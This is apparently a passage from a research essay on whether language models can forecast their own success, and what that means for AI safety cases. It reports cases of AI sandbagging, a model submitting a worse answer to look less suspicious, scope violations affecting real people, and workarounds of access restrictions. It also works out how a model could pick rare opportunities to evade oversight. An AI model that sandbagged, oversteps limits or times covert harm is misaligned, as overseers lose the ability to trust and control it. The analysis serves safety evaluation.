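The researchers then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, using the same number of examples. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. They also gave some models further training that changed their behaviour without teaching them to predict it, and the models' predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

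One possible explanation is that a model starts to compute its reply internally and reads the answer from that computation. This would work for predicting the second character of a reply but not for predicting something that takes many steps to produce, and the models did struggle to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories. The training also failed to help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Success on a software repair depends on dozens of steps the model hasn't taken yet, so in this respect predicting it is more like predicting a property of a story.

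Another kind of evidence for introspection has since become less convincing. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) examines a year of experiments on "concept injection", in which researchers add the activations for a concept to a model and ask whether it notices anything. After repeating the experiments on a wide range of models, Shiller called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. The question is still open for the most plausible candidates, because only the leading companies can examine those models directly.

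Blandfort and Pawar came closer to testing capability self-estimates. Their study covered nine evaluations and 12 models, counting three models twice because they were tested with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured each model's accuracy on questions in different academic subjects. The researchers predicted those results in several ways and scored each method by how well its predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy across subjects. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell the model's strong subjects from its weak ones.

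| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with only a description of the test | 0.06 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with only a description | 0.10 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, with the exact questions (average) | 0.62 |
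| Other models' real accuracy (average) | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions greatly improved the model's predictions, but it made almost no difference whether the model was predicting its own results or those of AI agents in general. Other models' results were the best guide to a model's strong and weak subjects, and using them doesn't require asking the model anything.

The 0.62 for other models' predictions comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it doesn't show that any one of those models predicted the target's results better than the target did. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by checking whose results each model's answers fitted best. On the capability test, the answers fitted the model's own results only 0.03 better than they fitted other models' results.

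The capability test was also poorly suited to detecting self-knowledge. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, and the researchers estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a particular model. A model with excellent self-knowledge could therefore hardly have made better predictions than one with a good general picture of AI. Their other evaluations provide stronger evidence. In tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, as much as 97% of the variation was specific to the model, and the models still predicted their own behavior poorly. But those tests measured conduct rather than capability, and the models saw only the opening of what could be a long interaction.

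Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. Models predicted higher capability scores and lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. A tester could therefore reduce the bias by asking how a capable AI agent would do on the task. The answer might still be too high if the model being tested is weaker than the agents its estimate is based on.

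A model can make useful forecasts of its own success without self-knowledge. If it has learned which tasks AI models usually fail, it can give those tasks lower estimates and get an AUROC well above 0.5. Its estimates will be wrong on tasks where its performance differs from that of the models described in its training data.

### Underrating itself in general but not on hard tasks

New models learn from text written before they existed, so the models they have read about differ from them. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate how capable they are. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of general ability. Accurate estimates would have differed widely, because Fable 5.2 is among the strongest public models and Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line.

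Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test their own abilities, but this barely changed their self-assessments. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date, rather than from how well they performed.

Developers train these models on millions of practice attempts at very hard tasks, but the models seem to have no memory of how well they did. Variengien suspects that the models' picture of themselves comes mainly from descriptions of older models in their training text. The post presents its findings as quick experimental results, so they are suggestive at best.

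A model can underrate its general level and still overrate its chance of success on a particular hard task, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the study of 100 conjectures, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too optimistic.

A model needs information about how other models score to place itself on an index of general ability, but not to predict whether it can fix a particular bug. It might correctly predict which bugs it can fix and still give itself too low a score on the index, because the best models described in its training data scored much lower than today's.

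Hard tasks are also only a small part of general ability, so a model can underrate itself overall while overrating itself on hard tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten are ordinary and one is hard. A model solves 85% of the ordinary tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 77% overall. It expects to solve 70% of the ordinary tasks and 35% of the hard ones, or 66.5% overall. It therefore underrates itself by about 10 percentage points overall and overrates itself by 30 on the hard tasks. Claude Opus 5 likewise underrated most of the programs it rebuilt and greatly overrated its worst one.

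These arguments show that the two errors are compatible, but they don't explain why estimates on hard tasks are so high. If a model based its estimate for each task on its general picture of itself, a low opinion of its abilities would lower its estimates on hard tasks too. For example, thinking of itself as an older model should have made ChatGPT less hopeful about open conjectures. The optimism probably comes from considering the task itself, when the model thinks of an approach that looks promising and gives too little weight to the ways it could fail. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same model for both kinds of estimate on the same set of tasks.

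If the explanation is right, a model that greatly underestimates its general ability could still attempt a plan that has little chance of success, because it rated that particular plan highly.

### Learning from successes and failures

People who misjudge their abilities can correct themselves by trying tasks and seeing how they do. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do the same in the experiment where models chose their own contracts.

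Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts, with $1 at stake on each and a 50% chance that the model could solve the task. When it accepted a contract, it wrote the code, and the researchers told it whether the code had worked and how much money the model had made so far. All of this stayed in the conversation for the next contract. When it declined a contract, it got no such feedback.

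A model can learn a lot about its true success rate from eight contracts. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 90% every time, accepts the first eight contracts and fails four of them. That result is about 60 times as likely with a true success rate of 50% as with one of 90%. A model that reasoned well from this would make its ninth estimate much lower.

No model fully corrected its estimates. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. It still predicted success on nearly every contract and accepted about as many as before, and its average profit stayed close to zero.

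Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more with experience. But these models barely improved at telling the contracts they could complete from the ones they couldn't, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC, which measures this ability, didn't rise at all.

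A model can earn more by acting on its ranking of which tasks it is likely to complete, even if the ranking doesn't improve, as long as it is already better than chance. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1. If the model accepts 100 contracts and succeeds on 50, it makes no profit. If it instead declines the 50 it rates lowest and succeeds on 30 of the rest, it makes $10.

The models' choices also changed more than their stated estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average estimate fell only a little, but the share of contracts it accepted fell a lot, so it became much less willing to accept a contract at the same estimated chance of success. A tester who recorded only the stated probabilities would have missed most of the effect of experience.

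Models have no special advantage in learning from their own records. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons, a model saw its measured results on some parts of an evaluation and predicted its results on the rest. On the capability test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with the real results, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as an outside analyst with the same records. Across the evaluations as a whole, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.28. Models also predicted their own results no better from their own records than from another model's. A developer who keeps good records could therefore do at least as well by asking a different model for the forecast.

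A model keeps what it learns this way only while the record of its results is in its context. In a new conversation, it returns to its original estimates unless the software around it saves the record and shows it again. When the model's opponents are people, each failure that improves its estimate could also alert them.

### Rewarding correct decisions

Training can change a model's self-estimates permanently. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught small models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

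To find out which decision was right, the researchers first had the model attempt each question five times. They labelled a maths question "solve" if at least one attempt was correct. For multiple-choice science questions they required at least three correct attempts, because a model can easily guess right once. The maths threshold is generous, since a question that the model has a 20% chance of solving on each attempt will be labelled "solve" about 67% of the time.

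They then trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each containing brief reasoning and a decision. A decision that matched the label scored +1 and any other scored −1. Training then made responses more likely if they scored above the average for that question and less likely if they scored below it. If four of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones score 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below.

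When all 16 decisions are the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing. This was a problem because the untrained Qwen3 models chose "solve" almost every time. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on the 183 of the 2,260 maths questions where its decisions varied, then on the full set.

They measured the results with *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for "delegate" combines the share of the model's delegations that were right with the share of the questions it should have delegated that it did delegate. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the same score for "solve". A model that always makes the same choice scores poorly. If it can solve 82% of the questions and always chooses "solve", it is right 82% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.45 because its score for "delegate" is zero.

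Qwen3-4B's macro F1 in maths rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its accuracy at solving the problems stayed at 100.7% of the original. About 88% of its decisions were correct, compared with roughly 82% if it had always chosen "solve", so the improvement is smaller than the rise in macro F1 makes it look.

Much of the gain also came from recognising types of question. The maths questions came from three sources: grade-school word problems, competition problems and the much harder American AIME exams. A model could do well just by attempting the first type and delegating most of the last. To check, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source. This lowered macro F1 by only 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, so most of Qwen3-4B's 29-point gain probably came from matching its decisions to how well it does on each type. The drop shows that its decisions also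 reflected some differences between questions from the same source.

The decisions reflected the model's own abilities, not only how hard the problems were for models in general. Yang and colleagues tested the trained Qwen models on 722 coding problems and compared their decisions with the model's own success rate on each problem and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. When they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own. When they controlled for the model's own rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. These correlations are modest, but they are better evidence of self-knowledge than Blandfort and Pawar found on academic subjects. Yang and colleagues also looked at individual problems, where models differ more than they do across whole subjects.

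### Why training on the labels damaged the model

A simpler method is *supervised training*, in which the model sees a question with the correct label and learns to reproduce the label. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, it kept only 13.3% of its accuracy in maths, so a model that had solved 70 questions in 100 would now solve about nine. Across the six models they trained, supervised training on labels alone left an average of 34% of the original accuracy in maths and 20% in science.

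The model most likely lost accuracy because it was learning to answer hard problems with a single word. Nothing in the training rewarded it for working through a solution, so it stopped doing so. Two other versions of the training support this explanation. When the examples included some reasoning before the label, Qwen3-4B kept 95% or 96% of its accuracy. When the researchers also mixed in ordinary problem-solving, it kept all of it. Reinforcement learning reduces accuracy less, partly because the model learns from text it wrote itself. The researchers also used smaller training steps and penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

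The damage also made the training labels wrong, because they described what the model could do before training. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and learns to label all 100 correctly. If training leaves it able to solve only 11 of those 80, then 69 of its "solve" decisions are now wrong, even though they all match the labels. Something like this happened to Qwen3-4B. When the researchers compared its decisions with its new abilities, its macro F1 had fallen to 0.41, which was lower than before any training.

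Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. They trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so the trained models were partly describing how they had behaved before training. Another round of training on new records could change the behaviour again. The process succeeds only if it reaches a point where the model's description is still correct after the training that taught it.

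They also suggest why Binder and colleagues had more success. A model computes the second character of its reply while processing a single prompt, so training can teach it to report that character. It doesn't compute its success rate across many different tasks at any one moment, so training can only teach it that rate as a fact, which becomes false if the model changes.

Training that preserves the model's ability largely avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues retested their models after reinforcement learning and found that 4.5% of the "solve" and "delegate" labels had changed. Retesting an unchanged model would have changed about 5.4% of them by chance, so the training had no detectable effect on which questions the models could solve.

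### What the training teaches

A model that learns to predict its own success might have learned to detect its mistakes, or only how well it does on familiar kinds of question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities. They took ten small models and trained a copy of each to predict the original's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before the original answered. The copies could no longer answer questions, but the originals were unchanged, so the training didn't affect the accuracy being predicted.

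The training appeared to work very well. On topics held back from training, the correlation between predicted and real accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. (The method of asking changed too. The untrained models wrote down a number, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their activations.)

The researchers then compared the predictions with two quantities. *Accuracy* was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. *Output consistency* measured how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not it was right. If a question has *M* options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities (a measure of their spread), consistency is 1 − *H*/log *M*. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

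Accuracy and consistency usually rise together, because a capable model mostly favours correct answers. But when a model is confidently wrong, its consistency can be high while its accuracy is low. For example, if it gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated closely with accuracy (0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B). The same type of model, tested on medical topics it hadn't trained on, made predictions that correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It gave high estimates to many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never estimated an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, though its accuracy on many questions was lower.

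The same thing happened when the researchers trained models on arithmetic and tested them on science and medicine. The less a question resembled the training questions, the more the prediction depended on consistency. Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to two ways of knowing someone. A model can learn how well it does on a topic from its own results, as an outsider could. Or it can use the consistency of its answer, which works on any topic but can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. The models learned to use consistency early in training and their accuracy on particular topics later.

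This makes the transfer that Yang and colleagues found less impressive. After training only on maths or science, their Qwen3-4B also made better decisions about coding problems, with macro F1 rising from 0.41 to 0.57 or 0.63. It may have been relying on how consistent its answers were. Consistency differs between models, so it could also explain the correlation with the model's own success rate. In maths, checking whether Qwen3-4B gave the same answer five times scored 0.78, almost as high as the trained model's 0.80, though it required generating five full solutions first. Neither team tested whether the reinforcement-trained models still missed their confident errors.

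The two studies are also hard to compare directly. Yax and colleagues tested models that answered without reasoning first and could choose the same wrong option every time. Yang and colleagues tested models that worked through open-ended problems, where repeated attempts are less likely to end in the same wrong answer, so consistency should be a better guide to success there. Both studies used models far smaller than the best current ones.

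If larger models learn in the same way, training would leave them with a weakness in contests against people. Developers have plenty of maths problems to train on but few records of contests with human opponents, so a trained model would have to rely on its confidence in its plan. For example, a model might consistently and confidently predict that a reviewer will skim a long file, and be wrong because this reviewer reads every line. This is an extrapolation from multiple-choice questions, and nobody seems to have tested it.

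### How long a measurement stays valid

Retraining can change a model's success rate as well as its estimates. Overconfidence can fall mainly because a model solves more tasks, as it did with Tmax-9B's extra training, and it can rise because a model solves fewer. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance of success and succeeds 50% of the time. If retraining left its estimates unchanged but lowered its success rate as much as the bare labels lowered Qwen3-4B's, it would succeed about 7% of the time, and its overconfidence would rise from 20 percentage points to 63.

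Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether a model's self-estimates have changed. A developer who checked only Qwen3-4B's maths scores would have concluded that reinforcement learning had changed nothing important.

A measurement therefore applies to one version of a model with particular tools and instructions. It should be confirmed by a new test after any further training, rather than after a set number of months. Even without retraining, it may not describe a model that can see its own recent results, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was making very different choices by its fifth contract.

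Repeating the original test is a good start, but it can mislead if the new training included the test questions or similar ones, because the model may have learned how well it does on those in particular. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that its estimates would then look excellent on the old test and be much worse elsewhere. A better retest would add new tasks of the same kind and tasks unlike anything in the training. It would also report results separately for tasks where the model makes the same mistake every time, because training seems least likely to teach it to foresee those failures.

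The retest also has to be large enough. With 200 tasks in each test and a success rate near 50%, the measured success rate could change by 10 percentage points between tests by chance, so a fall in overconfidence from 20 points to 12 might be due to chance too. Using some of the same tasks both times reduces this noise, as long as the model hasn't trained on them.

Evidence that a model judges its own chances badly could go out of date especially quickly. Yang and colleagues needed only 2,260 maths questions with known answers to train a model to judge them better, and they took the labels from the model's own attempts. Companies have a reason to do this kind of training, because they save money when a small model passes only the questions it is likely to get wrong to a larger one. In the tests, Qwen3-4B got 80% of maths questions right when it could pass some to a much larger model, compared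 with 69% by itself and 72% when it passed on the same number at random. The training also helped with coding, so a developer who trains a model to hand over difficult maths questions should retest its estimates on other kinds of work.

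## Using self-estimates in a safety case

If tests show that a model predicts its own success poorly, a developer could argue that it is safe to release because, even if it had harmful aims, it could not tell which attempts were worth making. Anthropic has already made a cautious version of this argument.

### How a safety case is built

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. In their example, a diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (*inability*), is in jail (*control*) or does not steal (*trustworthiness*), or if the head of the security service says it is safe (*deference*). They expect developers to rely on inability first, then on the other arguments as systems become more powerful.

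Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the broad claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. One branch runs roughly as follows:

1. The system cannot help a non-expert find and exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior professional could.
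2. Hacking puzzles are a fair substitute for the real thing, so a system that does badly on them would also do badly in a real attack.
3. On these puzzles, the system does not bring a non-expert up to the junior professional's level.
4. The evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, and the system did not hold back.

The template also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the system does badly on. Outsiders could check the choice. Another defeater is that a skilled attacker might get more out of the system than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the danger level conservatively, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still be harmless.

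A safety case can allow for some risk. Clymer and colleagues require it to show that the probability of a catastrophe while the system is in use is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues avoid a number because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably.

### What Anthropic has argued

Arguments from inability get harder to make as models improve. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based part of its argument on the model's weak reliability on very complex tasks. Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

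Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview*, about a more capable model. Anthropic accepted that the model might be able to do every task in the harmful plans the report considered, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The remaining question was whether the model could carry out such a plan secretly and without practice.

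A model's ability to carry out some covert plans depends partly on self-knowledge, because it must act at the right moment and hold back at the wrong ones. Anthropic concluded that it had "some evidence" that Mythos Preview could not reliably judge good opportunities for covert action. At least one developer's safety argument therefore rests partly on a model being poor at judging its own chances.

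The evidence is limited. Anthropic had no test designed for this purpose, so it adapted two existing tests of covert behaviour by telling the model to act only when it was confident of success. In one, the model attempted only one task and succeeded at it more often than usual. In the other, it made fewer attempts, but a smaller share of them succeeded. Anthropic says the better result might be a coincidence, or that the model's chances might be easier to judge in that test. Neither test closely matches the decisions a real plan would require.

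Anthropic also relied on the model's weak self-knowledge when it considered whether the model might be sandbagging. The model scored slightly better on the covert tasks than earlier models had, and Anthropic doubted that it could have produced such a plausible result on purpose. As described earlier, an overconfident model would tend to miss the score it was aiming for.

This reasoning could become circular. If Mythos Preview knew its abilities better than the tests suggest, it would be better at both choosing when to act and faking the test results. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence, and found some by reading records of the model's work. The records mostly supported Anthropic's view, but in one the model deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

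In its broader argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

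### What the claim is worth

Self-estimates could support the claim that a model cannot tell which of its harmful attempts would succeed. This claim is weaker than the usual inability claim, because it allows that some attempts would succeed.

Suppose a model comes across 1,000 opportunities to do something harmful, and an attempt would succeed in 50 of them. If the model can't tell which 50, then on average 5% of its attempts will succeed, however many it makes.

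Now suppose it can tell to some extent, and picks 30% of the winnable opportunities and 10% of the rest. It makes 15 attempts that succeed and 95 that fail, so 15 out of 110, or 13.6%, succeed. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a share *w* of opportunities is winnable, and the model picks a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the others, the share of its attempts that succeed is

*wa*/(*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

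The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an attempt succeeds are the odds that a random opportunity is winnable, multiplied by *a*/*b*. Here the starting odds are 1 to 19 and *a*/*b* is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19. A model with a decision threshold of 90% needs odds of 9 to 1, so *a*/*b* would have to be 171 rather than the 3 in this example.

However, a model can raise its success rate by being more selective. If its estimates for winnable and unwinnable opportunities both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, picking 30% of the winnable ones and 10% of the unwinnable ones implies an AUROC of about 0.70. With the same AUROC, a model selective enough to pick only 1% of the unwinnable opportunities would pick about 6% of the winnable ones, and 23% of its attempts would succeed. If it picked only 0.1% of the unwinnable ones, it would act about once in 700 opportunities,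 and 34% of its attempts would succeed. An AUROC therefore doesn't show how dangerous a model would be if it waited for its best opportunities. The reviewer also needs to know how often the model succeeds when its estimates are highest.

The model's chances also improve if some of its failures go unnoticed. Suppose developers stop the model after the first failure they notice. If they notice every failure, its chance of succeeding stays at 13.6%. If they notice only half, the chance rises to 24%.

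None of these figures comes close to an acceptable risk of 0.1%. To meet that threshold with a 13.6% success rate, the developer would have to show that the chance of the model making even one attempt was below about 0.7%. If the model had no self-knowledge and couldn't rank its opportunities at all, the limit would be 2%, which is less than three times as high.

The claim is even less useful for a more capable model. If half of all opportunities were winnable, a model that picked at random would succeed half the time, and an *a*/*b* of only 9 would be enough for a 90% success rate. The claim is useful only while most attempts would fail, so a safety case also needs evidence that the model's abilities are limited.

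Overconfidence by itself is weak reassurance, because an overconfident model can still succeed on some attempts. For example, if the model estimates a 95% chance of success for each of the 110 opportunities it picks and succeeds on 15 of them, it is overconfident by 81 percentage points.

If the model learned to correct its estimates, it would estimate its chance of success at the true figure of 13.6%. Because this is below its decision threshold of 90%, it would wait for better opportunities, and developers would no longer see the 95 failures that had warned them.

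### Reasons to doubt the claim

A model that can rank its chances of success well could give poor estimates on purpose. The usual check for a hidden ability is to train the model on examples of the task done well and see whether it improves. Here, the examples would be tasks paired with the model's own results. If the model still ranked its chances badly after this training, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a bad result before training.

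Clymer and colleagues point out that such training can fail to reveal an ability, for instance if it uses too few examples or if an advanced system resists it. Self-estimates add another problem because they are checked against the model's own attempts, which it could fail deliberately. It also helps to vary the consequences of a high estimate and see whether the model's answer changes. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically on the covert tasks, which is one reason the company could not rule out sandbagging.

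Results on coding tasks also may not carry over to contests with people. Goemans and colleagues address the general problem by asking for evidence that substitute tasks predict real performance. This evidence can come from experts or from experiments that show how people of known skill do on the substitute tasks.

Clymer and colleagues add that developers can show a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of a task. A tester could ask the model to pick winnable matches in a harmless contest, such as chess, and tell it each opponent's rating and record. A model that ranked its chances badly even with this help would probably do worse against people whose strength it had to guess. But the tester would have to show that the harmless contest was easier to judge. Anthropic's two tests gave conflicting results even though they were much more alike than chess and a cyberattack are.

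Users could also tell the model how it did on past tasks. Evaluators can account for this by including that record in the test. When Barkan and colleagues showed models their own results, several became more willing to decline tasks, but their ranking of tasks by chance of success barely improved. In that test, a claim about ranking would have mostly held, while a claim about overconfidence would have been much weaker.

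Besides passing on a record, an attacker may use knowledge of the target that the model lacks, or ask a different model to make the forecast. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, an outside model with the same records predicted results slightly better than the model itself did. Goemans and colleagues measure what a person can do with the system's help, and a safety case about misuse should also measure how well a person can forecast with that help. It would have to show that the user and the model together could not tell which attempts would succeed.

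Retraining can also change the estimates. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. This works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can train it to predict its own success, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. The developer should make the claim about such a model only if it has tried that training itself and the model's ranking stayed poor.

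Finally, an attempt can do harm whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

The best reply is to limit the claim to plans where failure does little damage. Suppose the model makes 110 attempts and a failure does a tenth as much harm as a success. With the ranking in the example, the total harm equals that of 24.5 successes. If the model picked at random, the total would be about 16, or 35% less. If a failure does half as much harm as a success, random picking reduces the total by only 8%. In that case, a model's inability to choose well offers hardly any protection, and the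 harm depends mainly on how many attempts it makes.

### When good self-knowledge is wanted

Good self-knowledge can also prevent failures in ordinary work. Suppose an assistant gets 100 jobs and can do 70 of them. If it attempts every job, 30 fail. If it attempts 90% of the jobs it can do and 30% of those it can't, it completes 63, fails nine and hands back 28 to a person. Seven of those 28 are jobs it could have done, but the person has nine hidden failures to find instead of 30. The assistant is three times as likely to attempt a job it can do as one it can't, the same ratio as in the harmful example.

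Self-knowledge lets a model stop or ask for help when it can't finish a job within the rules, but the model must also be willing to leave the job unfinished. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

At the level of skill in these examples, the benefits of accurate self-estimates seem larger than the risk. They could help an assistant avoid failures every day, while inaccurate ones give less than threefold protection against harmful attempts, and a small amount of training could remove that protection. It would be a mistake to keep a model's self-estimates inaccurate just to preserve this part of a safety case.

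This judgement would change if a model could rank opportunities well enough to find ones with a 90% chance of success. The possible harm would be much greater, and the extra benefit in ordinary work might be small. A developer could try to improve self-estimates on everyday tasks and check that the model did not also get better at picking contests it would win. The research on training suggests that some of the improvement, but perhaps not all, would carry over to contests.

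Another option is to have a separate program predict which jobs the model would fail and send those to a person. Users would get much of the benefit without the model learning to predict its own results. This would offer little protection against an attacker who could use both the model and the program. The model might also learn something from which jobs it was given.

### Questions for a reviewer

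Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a safety case alongside a *risk case*, in which an outside team argues that the system is dangerous. For a claim about self-knowledge, that team should look for the conditions in which the model ranks its chances of success most accurately.

The reviewer also needs the individual forecasts and results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's written report, which limits how far any reviewer can check the underlying tests. With the data in hand, a reviewer should ask:

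- *What did the developer test?* The answer should name the version of the model, its tools and the tasks. It should say whether the model gave its estimates before each attempt, whether it could see its past results, and whether anyone had tried to train it to do better.
- *Who was the opponent?* Results from tasks with no opponent, from contests with other models and from contests with people should be separate. For contests with people, the developer should say how skilled they were and whether they had time to study the model.
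- *How recent is the test?* Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, but the developer should also say whether it has retrained the model or changed its tools since the test.
- *How well did the model rank its chances?* The developer should give the AUROC with its range of uncertainty, and the success rate for the model's highest estimates.
- *How much margin is there?* Suppose the test covered 1,000 opportunities and gave the results in the example, with 15 successes in 110 attempts. Allowing for chance in how often the model picked each kind, the true success rate of its attempts could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. If the rest of the safety case can tolerate a success rate of 25%, the claim holds, but not by much. If the model improved until 10% of opportunities were winnable instead of 5%, the top of the range would rise to about 35% and the claim would fail, even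 though the model had become no better at judging its chances.
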